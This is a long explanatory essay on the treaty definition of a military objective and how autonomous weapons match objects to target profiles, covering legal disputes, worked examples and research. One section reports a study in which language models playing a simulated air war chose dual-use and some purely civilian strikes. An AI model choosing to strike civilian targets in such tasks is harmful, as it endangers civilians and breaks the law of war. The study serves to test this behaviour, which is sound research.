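# The Article 52(2) definition of a military objective and target selection by autonomous weapons

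## What Article 52(2) allows to be attacked

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I (1977) defines which objects an armed force may attack in war. Whether an object qualifies depends on what it contributes to the enemy's military action at the time and on what the attacker would gain from its loss. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a target profile that people set earlier, so its users have to judge in advance whether the objects it strikes will meet this test at the moment of the strike.

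An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its target profile is the stored set of features, such as a vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, that triggers a strike when the weapon's sensors detect a matching object. Such a weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts mines among existing autonomous weapons, along with the close-in systems that defend against incoming missiles. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions with a June 2026 draft by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of states that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft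 adds "identify" to "select" and "engage". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, holds that no one can agree on what the term means. The three definitions Sari compares have enough in common for the law on objects, because in each of them the weapon, not its user, finds the particular object it hits.

### The treaty and its reach

Additional Protocol I supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and is part of international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict), which governs how parties fight an armed conflict. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the law of war, traces the phrase "military objective" to a non-binding set of air warfare rules from 1923. His *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current Jus in Bello* notes that the 1949 conventions used the phrase without defining it. The Protocol provided the binding definition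 only in 1977.

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. States outside the treaty therefore make two of the best-known systems that Sari lists as forerunners of today's autonomous weapons, the American Phalanx gun and the Israeli Harpy loitering munition.

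Most of the rule still binds those states because it also exists as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and doesn't require their signature. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* treats the customary version as binding on every state, in both interstate and civil wars. The Protocol formally covers only wars between states, but CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in a cyber law resource, notes that treaties on internal conflicts contain an identical definition. *Lawful targets of attack* (2016), a chapter in Dinstein's textbook on the conduct of hostilities, cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which called Article 52(2) widely accepted as custom. The United States also largely accepts the definition, with one important change of wording.

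### Nature, location, purpose and use

An object is a military objective if it passes both parts of the Article 52(2) test. First, it must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances ruling at the time. Neutralising an object means denying the enemy its use without destroying it.

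An object's nature is its inherent character. A tank is a clear example because it is made for fighting. The ICRC gives a short list of such objects: weapons and weapon systems, military radars, and typical military vehicles such as armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Dinstein's much longer list includes arms factories, power plants that serve the military, main railway lines, and major motorways with their bridges. No treaty settles the question with a list. Dinstein regrets this because attackers have a duty of target verification, which requires them to do everything feasible to check that a target is a military objective, and he thinks the abstract definition gives them no workable test.

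Location covers places that have military value because of where they are, even if nothing else about them is military. A hill can qualify if an army holding it could watch and shell the road below, and so can a mountain pass or a spit of land at a harbour mouth. An ordinary building can also qualify by its location; Dinstein's example is a supermarket inside a sprawling military base.

Purpose means intended future use. A bridge that an enemy column is about to cross meets the first part of the test because of the plan to cross it, even though it has not yet helped the enemy. Applying this criterion depends on how well the attacker knows the plan. Dinstein accepts an attack on a luxury liner that a government has openly earmarked as a troop ship, provided it has stopped carrying ordinary passengers. When field intelligence reports that the enemy means to store munitions in a school, he rejects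 an attack until the munitions have actually moved in. These answers are slightly hard to reconcile, since both cases involve future use, but the difference seems to be how far he trusts the evidence. He cites the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy as a warning. Allied aircraft bombed it in 1944 on the assumption that any army would use such a good observation point, but the German army had not used it.

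"Use" refers to an object's present function. A hotel that houses troops is a military objective by use, and it stops being one when they leave, unless it is put to another military use.

These headings overlap. A bridge, for example, can count as a military objective by location because it spans a barrier, by purpose because troops will need it, or by nature because it carries a trunk road. Some lawyers have compared a bridge to a school, whose status depends entirely on the situation. Dinstein finds the comparison specious and would treat nearly all bridges as military objectives, except those with no actual or potential military use. Anyone drawing up a list of permitted targets for a weapon would first have to choose between these positions.

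### How much contribution, and what kind of advantage

The words "effective" and "definite" are meant to keep the definition from covering everything. IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute, explains an effective contribution as one that enables the forces using an object, or sheltering in it, to carry out their operations. The contribution need not be tied to a particular battle. Dinstein asks for a close connection to military action in general, which a depot far behind the front can have.

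A definite advantage is one that an attacker can perceive and describe, rather than one that might turn up. It must also be military. On Dinstein's reading, bombing something to change the enemy's position in peace talks does not count, although at least one American writer has argued that it should. On the dominant view, attackers may weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, so an air raid of no value in itself can qualify if it draws the enemy's attention to the wrong sector of the front. But the whole attack is a finite event, so an attacker cannot point to the general benefit of winning the war.

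An object's status can change because Article 52(2) applies "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A church is a civilian object and remains one if it becomes a hospital, but it becomes a military objective if snipers climb the steeple.

Both parts of the test must be met together, as *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt 2026) states for civilian infrastructure. Each part can rule out an object that meets the other. Dinstein quotes a well-known textbook's view that one cannot imagine an object that helps one side and whose loss would not help the other, which would make the second part redundant. But suppose the enemy has a full ammunition depot on an island and has lost every means of moving the shells off it or using them there. The depot is military in character, yet blowing it up may change nothing. The first part matters if an attacker flattens an apartment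 block so that fleeing residents will clog the roads that enemy tanks need. The delay may be a real military gain, but the attack fails the first part because the block was contributing nothing to anyone's military action. According to the ICRC, an object is not a military objective if destroying it does not yet offer a definite advantage, or no longer does.

### A bus over four days

Whether Article 52(2) allows an object to be attacked can change quickly, as a hypothetical civilian bus shows. The case is based on the ICRC's example of a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily requisitions to take soldiers to the front.

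On Monday the bus runs its normal route through a town. It does not contribute to military action, by its nature or otherwise, and destroying it would not weaken the enemy army, so it meets neither part of the test. The evidence, visible to anyone watching, is the commuters at the stops and the driver keeping to the timetable.

On Tuesday, while the bus is still carrying commuters, the army orders the bus company to hand it over the next morning. An attacker who has intercepted the order could argue that the bus now meets the first part of the test by purpose, but the argument is weak while the ordinary service continues, and Dinstein's condition about the liner would count against it. The second part is also doubtful, because the loss of one empty bus matters only if the army has no other. The attacker would need to know that, and a general belief that armies find buses useful is not evidence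 of it.

On Wednesday soldiers board the bus and it drives them to the front. Both parts of the definition are met, because the bus contributes to military action through its use and destroying it keeps reinforcements from arriving. To know this, someone would have to see the soldiers get on, follow the bus from a barracks, or have reliable word of the transport plan. A close parallel is the Paris taxis that the French army commandeered in September 1914 to carry reserves to the Marne. Dinstein treats them as the leading example of objects that became military objectives through use.

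Wednesday evening is harder because the bus is empty and heading away from the front. If the army is running it as a shuttle, the military use arguably continues between loads, and destroying the bus reduces what the army can move the next day, so both parts of the definition can still be met. If the army has finished with the bus, neither part is met. The two situations look the same from the air, so to tell them apart an attacker would need the transport orders or would have to watch long enough to see the bus go back for more soldiers.

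By Thursday the company has its bus back and families are using it to leave town. The bus no longer contributes to military action, so destroying it no longer offers a military advantage. Evidence of the return could be a handover message or civilians boarding the bus. A new order to requisition the bus next week would again raise the question of whether its purpose makes it a military objective.

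The bus kept the same length, outline and engine heat while its passengers and the army's orders changed. A weapon activated on Wednesday with a target profile based on the bus's shape would still match the bus on Thursday.

### Civilian objects and cases of doubt

The treaty defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective, so there is no category in between. Commentators often call power grids, ports and bridges "dual-use" because both soldiers and civilians depend on them, but the term has no legal effect of its own. An object that passes both parts of the test is a military objective, however many civilians rely on it. Any other object is civilian, even if it might one day be useful to an army.

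In 1991 the coalition fighting Iraq attacked the country's integrated electricity grid. The strikes impaired air defences but also stopped water pumps, and nobody could separate a hospital's power from the rest of the supply on the same lines. Dinstein concludes that the grid was still a military objective. Civilian harm is assessed under the separate rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Some military objectives also have specific protection. Article 56 of the Protocol, for example, largely bars attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations where the attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses.

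Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, home or school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. Evidence can rebut this presumption, and fire from a minaret is enough to do so. At the drafting conference, some delegations wanted an exception for the zone where the two armies are in contact, but they lost the vote. The treaty gives no figure for how much doubt it takes to bar an attack.

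The scope of the presumption is uncertain. Its wording covers only doubt about whether an object is in military *use*, but the ICRC also applies it to objects that might qualify by location or purpose. It does not cover tanks. Its application to trains is disputed. Dinstein would allow an attack on an inter-urban train seen from the air if nothing marks its passengers as civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that favors civilian status in cases of doubt. Earlier editions of the US military's Law of War Manual rejected the presumption outright, partly because it would encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. After sustained criticism, the Department of Defense changed its position in 2023, and the updated manual describes a legal duty to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

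### Objects that pay for the war

In the first part of the test, a US Navy handbook replaces the treaty's "military action" with the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". According to Dinstein, the handbook's 1999 annotated edition says that attackers may strike economic targets that support the enemy's fighting capability indirectly but effectively. Its example is from the American Civil War, when Union forces destroyed raw cotton in Confederate territory because cotton sales paid for almost all Confederate arms and ammunition.

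This argument has some merit. The treaty requires an effective contribution but does not say it must be direct, and Dinstein himself accepts that an object can qualify without a direct connection to combat. If an army buys nearly all its weapons with the income from one crop, burning that crop may weaken the army more than sinking a patrol boat would.

Dinstein replies that the link between a crop and a weapon is too remote, because a government can spend export income on anything. If income from cotton counts, so does income from coffee or bananas, and in a long war almost every civilian activity helps to sustain the war effort in some way. He does not object to "war-fighting", which he reads as equivalent to military action. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare published in 1995, rejected the "war-sustaining" wording.

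The critics have the better case on the text, since "military action" is a poor description of selling cotton. In practice, though, the two sides disagree about fewer targets than the argument suggests. Dinstein is willing to treat refineries, coal mines and perhaps oil installations of every kind as military objectives because they form the infrastructure of military industry. An American planner might strike the same refinery for the revenue it brings in. The two views lead to different results for a warehouse of export goods that provides the army with money but no fuel or steel.

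### Whether military nature is enough

The other dispute is whether the second part of the test, that destroying the object must offer a definite advantage that day, still applies when the object is military by nature.

Dinstein says that an object with an inherent military character "automatically constitutes a legitimate target for attack in wartime". He dismisses other lawyers' doubts about deserted barracks, saying that barracks are a military objective whether or not anyone is inside. This view makes practical sense. Troops can return to a barracks tomorrow, and a parked tank needs only a crew, so denying either to the enemy nearly always has some military value.

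The structure of Article 52(2) counts against this view. It joins its two parts with "and", and it ties the second to the circumstances ruling at the time without exempting any object. The ICRC reads it the same way and says users of autonomous weapons must ensure that whatever triggers a strike will satisfy both parts at the time of the strike. It accepts that the contribution of objects military by nature varies less with context, and it rejects classifying whole categories in advance "except to some extent" for such objects. The ICRC is thus describing a lower risk, without saying that an object's nature alone satisfies the definition. Its proposal to limit autonomous weapons to these objects rests on the same reasoning.

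The two readings give the same result for a working tank in enemy hands. They differ in marginal cases, such as the stranded depot or a tank that burned out last week and that nobody can repair. Dinstein could reply that the burned-out tank has lost its military nature and so fails the first part of the test, which would bring him to the ICRC's answer. He could not say the same of the depot, because its shells still work. The reading that treats the second part as a separate requirement fits the words better, and it means that even for plainly military objects someone has to consider whether the strike will still achieve anything when it happens.

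## How an autonomous weapon matches an object to a category

When a gun crew fires at a tank, someone has selected that particular tank. The people who launch an autonomous weapon select only a category of object, so their judgment about whether such objects are military objectives under Article 52(2) must be translated into features the weapon's sensors can detect.

### From a category to a strike

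Before launch, people choose a category, such as mobile rocket launchers, and judge whether objects of that kind are military objectives by their nature, location, purpose or use. They then create a target profile, which describes the category in terms a sensor can register. They also set a match threshold, which is how closely an object must resemble the profile before the weapon treats it as a target. Finally, they choose a search area and activate the weapon.

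After activation, the weapon scans the area and compares what it detects with the profile. If an object passes the threshold, the weapon strikes it. In Sari's account, a positive match replaces validation and approval, the steps at which a military headquarters would normally confirm that a target is lawful and clear it for attack.

Richard Moyes, who wrote a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles for the British non-profit Article 36, calls this the "sensor-analysis-force process". He contrasts weapons that search for a type of object, which need a description of it to work, with ordinary shells and bombs. A commander who orders a shelling chooses a place and a time, believing the target will be there, so the shell needs no description of the target.

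A crude target profile can match civilian objects as well as military ones. An anti-vehicle mine, for example, might explode under anything that presses on it with more than 150 kilograms, including an ammunition lorry or a tractor. Weight here is a proxy feature, a detectable feature that stands in for the legally relevant fact. Other weapons use heat and shape, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. Moyes draws the profile and the intended targets as two overlapping circles, and the user has to manage the parts that don't overlap. A very narrow profile will miss intended targets whose readings differ slightly from it, while a loose one will include objects the user didn't mean to hit. A commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on engine heat needs to know that civilian engines are hot too, and whether there are any nearby.

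### The four components of target verification

Sari divides the duty of target verification into four components. The first two are gathering information about the object and its surroundings, and assessing how reliable that information is. The third, legal characterisation, is judging that the facts make the object a military objective. The fourth, individuation, is confirming that the object the attacker is about to hit is the one that the information and the legal judgement relate to.

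Sari finds all four in NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Staff locate a possible target and collect intelligence about it in a folder, with advice from lawyers. After quality control of the intelligence, reviewers validate the target by deciding whether it is lawful. Just before the strike, the crew makes a "positive identification" by eye or with electronic equipment. Weeks can pass between the review and the strike, and the reviewers work from the folder without seeing the object, so individuation needs its own step. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military by nature must still determine whether the shape on a screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

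An autonomous weapon takes over part of this work. Lawyers dispute whether the law permits that, but it is easier to establish which tasks the weapon performs and which people perform. Sari does this for two cases he bases on real Israeli weapons.

### Radar emissions and learned features

The Harpy is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. Before launch, its users program it with a search area and a library of signals from known hostile air-defence radars, but they don't need to know where any radar is. The Harpy flies to the area, picks up radar emissions and compares each with the library. When one matches, it dives onto the transmitter, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

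The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by Rafael. In its standard use, the crew choose a target type and assign a specific target to each bomb before release. Software then compares the view from the bomb's camera with features that it derived earlier, by machine learning, for that target type. In Sari's hypothetical extension of this use, such a weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. It classifies what it finds, ranks the matches, divides its attack among them and tracks each chosen object until impact. The extension is plausible, since Rafael has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade.

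| Component of verification | Harpy case | Extended SPICE-250 case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects emissions in the area | People prepare profiles for several categories; the weapon scans the area and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon scores each signal | People set the required certainty; the weapon scores each object |
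| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, for every category |
| Individuating the target | The weapon, which strikes at once | The weapon, which must then keep track of the object until impact |

The row on reliability needs a caveat because Sari counts matching an object to a set level of confidence as an assessment of reliability, but a match score measures only how closely the object resembles the profile. When people build and test the profile, they have to determine whether that resemblance is good evidence of a military objective.

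The Harpy's method is fairly reassuring because the weapon detects the same feature that defines the category. People have decided that radars sending certain signals may be attacked, and the weapon looks for an object sending one of those signals. The signal also shows that the radar is working, which is some evidence that destroying it would bring a military advantage. The method can still fail, because a decoy that copied the signal would match as well.

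The proxy matters more in the extended SPICE-250 case. A self-propelled gun is a military objective because it is a gun in enemy hands, but the software detects only its appearance. A tracked crane or an inflatable dummy might look similar enough to pass the threshold. Users of a Harpy can expect few other things to send the signal it detects, but if the weapon uses a camera, they have to work out what else looks like a gun from above, in poor light and under a net. They may not know which features the software relies on, because the training process selected them.

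Sari also raises the possibility of software that keeps adjusting its own profiles or thresholds. Such software would no longer just apply a legal judgement that people had made, and might partly change it. Rafael describes the learning as taking place before the strike, so the real bomb does not obviously raise this problem.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that weapons for use against objects can often rely on very distinct markers of a type of vehicle or aircraft. It also considers machines generally more reliable at identifying such platforms than at judging whether a person is a combatant. This helps when an object's type makes it a military objective, but not with an object like the requisitioned bus, which looked the same every day.

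### A hundred vehicles

An invented example puts numbers on the difference. In both versions a weapon searches a road with 100 vehicles on it.

In case A, 10 of the vehicles are enemy tanks and 90 are civilian trucks. The profile matches 95% of tanks and 1% of trucks. On average, the weapon matches 9.5 tanks and 0.9 trucks, so about 91% of its 10.4 matches are tanks.

Users can improve this result by raising the threshold. Suppose the profile now matches 80% of tanks and 0.1% of trucks. The weapon then matches 8 tanks for every 0.09 trucks, so about 99% of its matches are correct, but it misses two tanks.

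The share of matches that are wrong depends on the traffic as much as on the software. On a road with 1 tank and 99 civilian trucks, the original profile will match 0.95 tanks and 0.99 trucks on average. More than half the matches are now trucks, though the weapon has not changed. A commander can therefore learn little from a test-range recognition rate without an estimate of what is on the road.

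In case B, all 100 vehicles are trucks of the same make. Ten are carrying troops to the front, which makes them military objectives by use, and the other 90 are making civilian deliveries. A weapon that recognizes trucks perfectly matches all 100, but 10% of the trucks it matches are military objectives.

A stricter threshold would not raise the share of matched trucks that have troops in them. If the weapon matched only half the trucks, it would match on average 5 with troops and 45 without, which is still 10%. The software already identifies trucks correctly, but it has no evidence of how they are being used.

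Suppose an observer outside a barracks reports which trucks the soldiers boarded. The report lists 8 of the 10 troop carriers and wrongly includes 2 other trucks. A weapon confined to the trucks in the report would be right eight times out of ten, but the whole improvement would come from the observer. The weapon might also no longer count as autonomous because, as Sari notes, the June 2026 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". A better sensor on the weapon could provide some evidence, but not necessarily enough to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A thermal camera might show people sitting in the back of a truck, but farm workers would look much like soldiers.

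Even a correct match does not show that an object meets the second part of the Article 52(2) test. The profile in case A would match a burned-out tank as readily as a working one, because it contains no information about what the attacker would gain.

### Attempts to put the rules into software

Some researchers have asked whether software could do more of the legal reasoning itself. An early attempt, the 2022 workshop paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, sketched a hypothetical system that takes over all of a commander's functions in choosing targets. The system combines techniques that learn from data, such as neural networks, to cope with a changing battlefield, and explicit rules, so that people can follow how it reached a result.

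The design follows the steps of a military targeting cycle, from analysing the commander's goals to assessing the damage afterwards. The check that a target is a military objective belongs to the second step, target analysis. For several neighbouring rules the paper provides formulas, which use IH for the expected incidental harm to civilians and MA for the military advantage. Proportionality becomes

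IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. To minimise harm, the system picks the option with the lowest ratio. Another formula covers Article 57(3), under which an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage must take the one that endangers civilians least. It compares two targets and selects the first if the advantages are about equal and the first would cause less harm; otherwise it selects the second. Read literally, it selects the second target even when the advantages are far apart, a situation that Article 57(3) doesn't cover.

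The target-analysis step has no such formula for deciding whether an object is a military objective. The system must collect information to establish that it is one. The second part of the Article 52(2) test could perhaps draw on MA, which is supposed to measure what an attack would gain, but Kwik and colleagues derive MA from the goals of the operation and concede that it is complex to quantify. They call their design deliberately optimistic and do not claim that anyone could build it. They aimed to show that, as far as programming goes, the task can be undertaken. They usefully put the rules in a workable order and identify the inputs the rules need, but supplying those inputs is the difficulty in case B.

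*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) continues the same researchers' work with a control framework meant to keep such devices within the targeting rules. In a 2026 book chapter that Sari quotes, Zurek and van Engers argue that the quality of the decision-making matters, not whether it is delegated to a machine. Sari considers it unrealistic, for now, to run the entire target selection process on board a deployed weapon. The weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence picture, and the ability to judge how far to trust its sources.

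### Language models choosing targets

A language model can pick targets without anyone writing targeting rules into it as formulas, so researchers have to test how it behaves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on what Drinkall calls dual-use targets (a bridge on a supply route, a telecoms hub, a power facility, a port and a railway station). Each model ran 30 simulations, for a total of 90.

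LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 17.43 dual-use strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 16.83 and Gemini-2.5 14.77. These differences were not statistically significant. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make at most 252 choices, so dual-use strikes made up roughly 6 to 7% of that maximum. All three models also struck purely civilian targets, from an average of 0.90 times per simulation for Gemini-2.5 to 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1.

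Drinkall ran the same crisis in three regions and changed nothing else. Gemini-2.5 chose about 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, a difference that is hard to justify.

The dual-use counts show how readily the models chose contested targets. Drinkall points out that they should not be read as counts of unlawful attacks. The benchmark also sorts targets by type in advance, regardless of what each one is being used for at the time, which is the same problem as with the identical trucks in case B. So the counts can't show how often a model applied Article 52(2) correctly.

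Drinkall also acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the listed options were strikes, that different prompts might have produced different results, and that there were no human players for comparison. The models chose from a list, as a planning staff might, and did not have to recognise an object from sensor data. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced all three models, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a current model would choose such strikes.

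## The argument that the definition cannot be programmed

A weapon that recognises trucks perfectly may still be unable to tell which ones carry soldiers. The ICRC bases a legal argument on this kind of difficulty in its position paper, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. It concludes that users of an autonomous weapon will find it "difficult, if not impossible" to ensure that the weapon strikes only military objectives, unless the targets are military by nature.

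### The argument in four steps

1. Whether an object qualifies by location, purpose or use depends on facts that can change quickly and on cues that nobody can list in full. To judge purpose, for example, an attacker has to work out what the enemy intends.
2. A target profile describes a type of object in general terms, and people fix it before activation.
3. Humans must determine whether an attack is lawful. Nobody intervenes after activation, so they have to make that determination at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active.
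4. Users can rarely do this for objects whose status may change before the strike, so they can hardly ever lawfully leave a weapon to select such objects.

According to the ICRC, a weapon that detects the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

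The conclusion allows exceptions. If an army has closed a road to civilians and is moving troops along it in requisitioned trucks, a user might be confident that any truck on that road in the next ten minutes will be a military objective. The argument also matters less for hills and bridges, because a commander who wants to hit one usually knows where it is and can choose it directly. It matters most for vehicles, boats and buildings that look the same whoever is using them.

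People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that sensors cannot detect the relevant facts, that no formula can capture an evaluative standard, and that only humans may apply the law. These claims need separate answers because better engineering could disprove the claim about sensors and might disprove the claim about formulas, but it has no bearing on who may apply the law.

### What sensors can detect

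A profile based on shape could not show whether the requisitioned bus was carrying soldiers or families. Sari reports a reply by the legal scholar Diego Mauri, who says that the argument from context "proves too much" and is ultimately a technological objection, which advances in machine learning may overcome. This is a good answer to the claim about sensors, because human analysts can't see an intention on a camera either. They learn of a troop movement by watching a barracks or reading an intercepted order, and in principle someone could give a machine the same information.

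Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) took a similar view early on in *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on these weapons. They held that Article 52(2) applies to autonomous weapons exactly as it does to any other weapon, and that critics should not hold machines to a higher standard than people. One of their examples is the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew believed the aircraft was descending to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The example shows that instruments can be more reliable than frightened people, but only when they directly measure the fact in question, as they do with altitude but not with an army's use of a bus.

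Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that in wars between regular armies, telling military equipment from civilian objects is often a simple matter of object recognition. This is plausible for tanks, fighter jets and bunkers. But Wood also notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults, which makes identification harder for people and machines. The ICRC's argument is mainly about such vehicles, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

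A weapon with poor information isn't necessarily unlawful, but its users may have to make up for what it lacks. Schmitt and Thurnher read the duty to verify targets as barring the use of an autonomous weapon on its own when an outside source would measurably improve identification and can feasibly be used. For example, an unmanned aircraft might first locate the enemy forces. Sari similarly holds that, other things being equal, people must take part when they can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine.

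### Whether a formula can capture the test

Even if an autonomous weapon had perfect information about a bus, including that it carried soldiers and that the enemy had forty other buses, someone would still have to judge whether destroying it offered a "definite" military advantage. More sensor data would not settle that question. The ICRC says the legal definitions call for "context-specific and values-based assessments" and cannot be entirely reduced to a quantitative formula.

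A system that learns from examples doesn't need a written formula, but it does need examples that people have labelled correctly. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, quoted in Jensen's *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), says the legal terms may be vague by design, so that commanders can use their judgement and defend it afterwards. If so, the precise labels "almost cannot exist". Jensen nevertheless finds no insurmountable legal obstacle here.

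One way round the problem is for people to make the value judgement and for software to apply it, as Schmitt and Thurnher propose for proportionality. A person would decide how much civilian harm destroying a tank could justify, set a cautious limit before launch, and not launch the weapon if that limit did not suit the state of the war. More advanced software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or for a tank heading towards the front. They concede that military advantage always depends on context, since destroying a tank far from the fighting brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops. They also thought machines were unlikely to assess advantage robustly on their own any time soon, but that forecast is thirteen years old and should carry little weight now.

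"Values-based" describes proportionality, which weighs civilian lives against military gains, better than it describes Article 52(2). Deciding whether a bus is a military objective mostly means estimating effects, such as whether its loss would delay reinforcements. Some policy questions remain, such as whether exports that fund the war count as military objectives, but a state can answer them before launch, as it must for its human pilots.

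Zurek and van Engers hold that the quality of the decision matters more than who makes it. This view is helpful here because people can test quality, for example by comparing a system's answers with those of experienced officers and lawyers. The test would work only for fairly clear cases, because where the experts disagree there would be no agreed answer to compare with. A weapon could hold fire in the other cases, though it would miss some lawful targets.

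The claim about formulas also rules out more than the ICRC wants. If nothing programmable could replace a judgement about military advantage, users could not let an autonomous weapon select even tanks as targets. The ICRC's point that a tank's contribution varies less with context is sensible about risk, but it implies that a fixed description is sometimes good enough.

### A weapon that interprets context

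A more capable weapon might not rely on a fixed profile. It could receive intelligence reports, watch a bus for an hour and strike only if it had good evidence that soldiers were aboard. People would still set the criterion in advance, but it would be "vehicles carrying enemy troops" instead of a certain length and outline. The ICRC's point about general profiles would then be much weaker, because the weapon could respond to facts that had changed since activation.

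The ICRC has a separate objection to such a weapon. It regards a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and equates using one with firing blind. It is especially worried about software that keeps learning after activation. A weapon could interpret context without learning during its mission, so this objection does not automatically exclude it. But interpreting context can make a weapon's strikes harder to predict. The user of a shape-matching weapon can list the things it might mistake for a military bus, while the user of a weapon that weighs dozens of cues may have no idea which combination will lead to a strike.

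Wood replies that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, not in every setting, and that people can make it more predictable by limiting its targets or choosing different munitions. That seems right, though incomplete. Users can know how often a system errs without being able to explain each result, but they would need realistic trials to find out, and an enemy who discovered the cues the system relies on could fake them.

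Even an excellent system of this kind would not answer one part of the ICRC's argument. The army may not yet have requisitioned the bus when someone activates the weapon, so no human could determine at that point that the bus is a military objective. Better software would not settle whether the law allows the weapon to make that determination later.

### Whether only humans may apply the law

The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reads this phrase as referring to people, who must judge whether their attacks are lawful and remain accountable for them. On this reading, machines may carry out technical tasks but may not determine whether an object is a military objective. The ICRC also points to the Group of Governmental Experts, which affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully.

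Jensen disagrees, reading Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that someone or something must complete. On this reading, the aim should be the best possible application of the law, whether or not a human achieves it. The delegates who negotiated the Protocol argued over which ranks the phrase "plan or decide" should cover. Switzerland, for instance, feared that it would put too much responsibility on junior soldiers. Sari adds that the equally authentic French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to natural persons.

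None of this wording is decisive. The negotiators of the 1970s had little reason to think about delegating the decision to software, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have allowed it. States have not settled the matter since. The June 2026 draft of the "rolling text", the chair's successive versions of possible rules for these weapons, calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a human must make every legal assessment, or only that a human must be accountable for it.

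Sari's main argument is that users cannot finish verifying a target when they activate an autonomous weapon. Individuation, one of the four components of target verification, requires a particular object, and at activation there isn't one yet. The duty to verify continues until the weapon has singled something out.

Anyone who says that legal assessments may never be delegated must therefore either hold that all autonomous weapons are unlawful or let the weapon do part of the verifying. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the first position because they think automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that the law demands. The ICRC does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful, so on Sari's reasoning it has to give up its categorical rule.

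The ICRC's best answer starts from its view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. It cites a treaty on mines under which several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If users have made sure that everything in the area that could trigger a strike is a military objective, they have also made sure of this for whichever object does trigger one. Matching a sensor reading to a profile is then a technical task, and a human has judged beforehand whether the weapon does it reliably enough.

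Sari doubts that the technical can be separated from the legal so neatly, because the match is itself part of verifying the target. That criticism is fair, but the ICRC could accept it and keep most of its practical conclusion. Even if the law allows machines to verify targets, a weapon that only compares shapes cannot verify that a bus is carrying soldiers. It would therefore fail Sari's test, which is whether a machine can perform a task to the standard the law sets for people.

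Sari and the ICRC disagree about more capable weapons. Sari would allow people to delegate all four components to a system that could verify targets well enough, if the military benefit of relying on it outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. That might be so when waiting for a human would let the target escape. The ICRC would still require a human determination, however good the system was.

Sari's view has a drawback too. Nobody can complete a proportionality assessment before there is a target, so that duty would also continue after activation. The weapon would have to send information back to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians.

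### One object or a class of objects

Article 51(4)(a) of the Protocol treats an attack as indiscriminate if it is "not directed at a specific military objective". Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy any enemy tank it finds in a valley. The specific objective could be either the tanks in the valley as a group or each individual tank.

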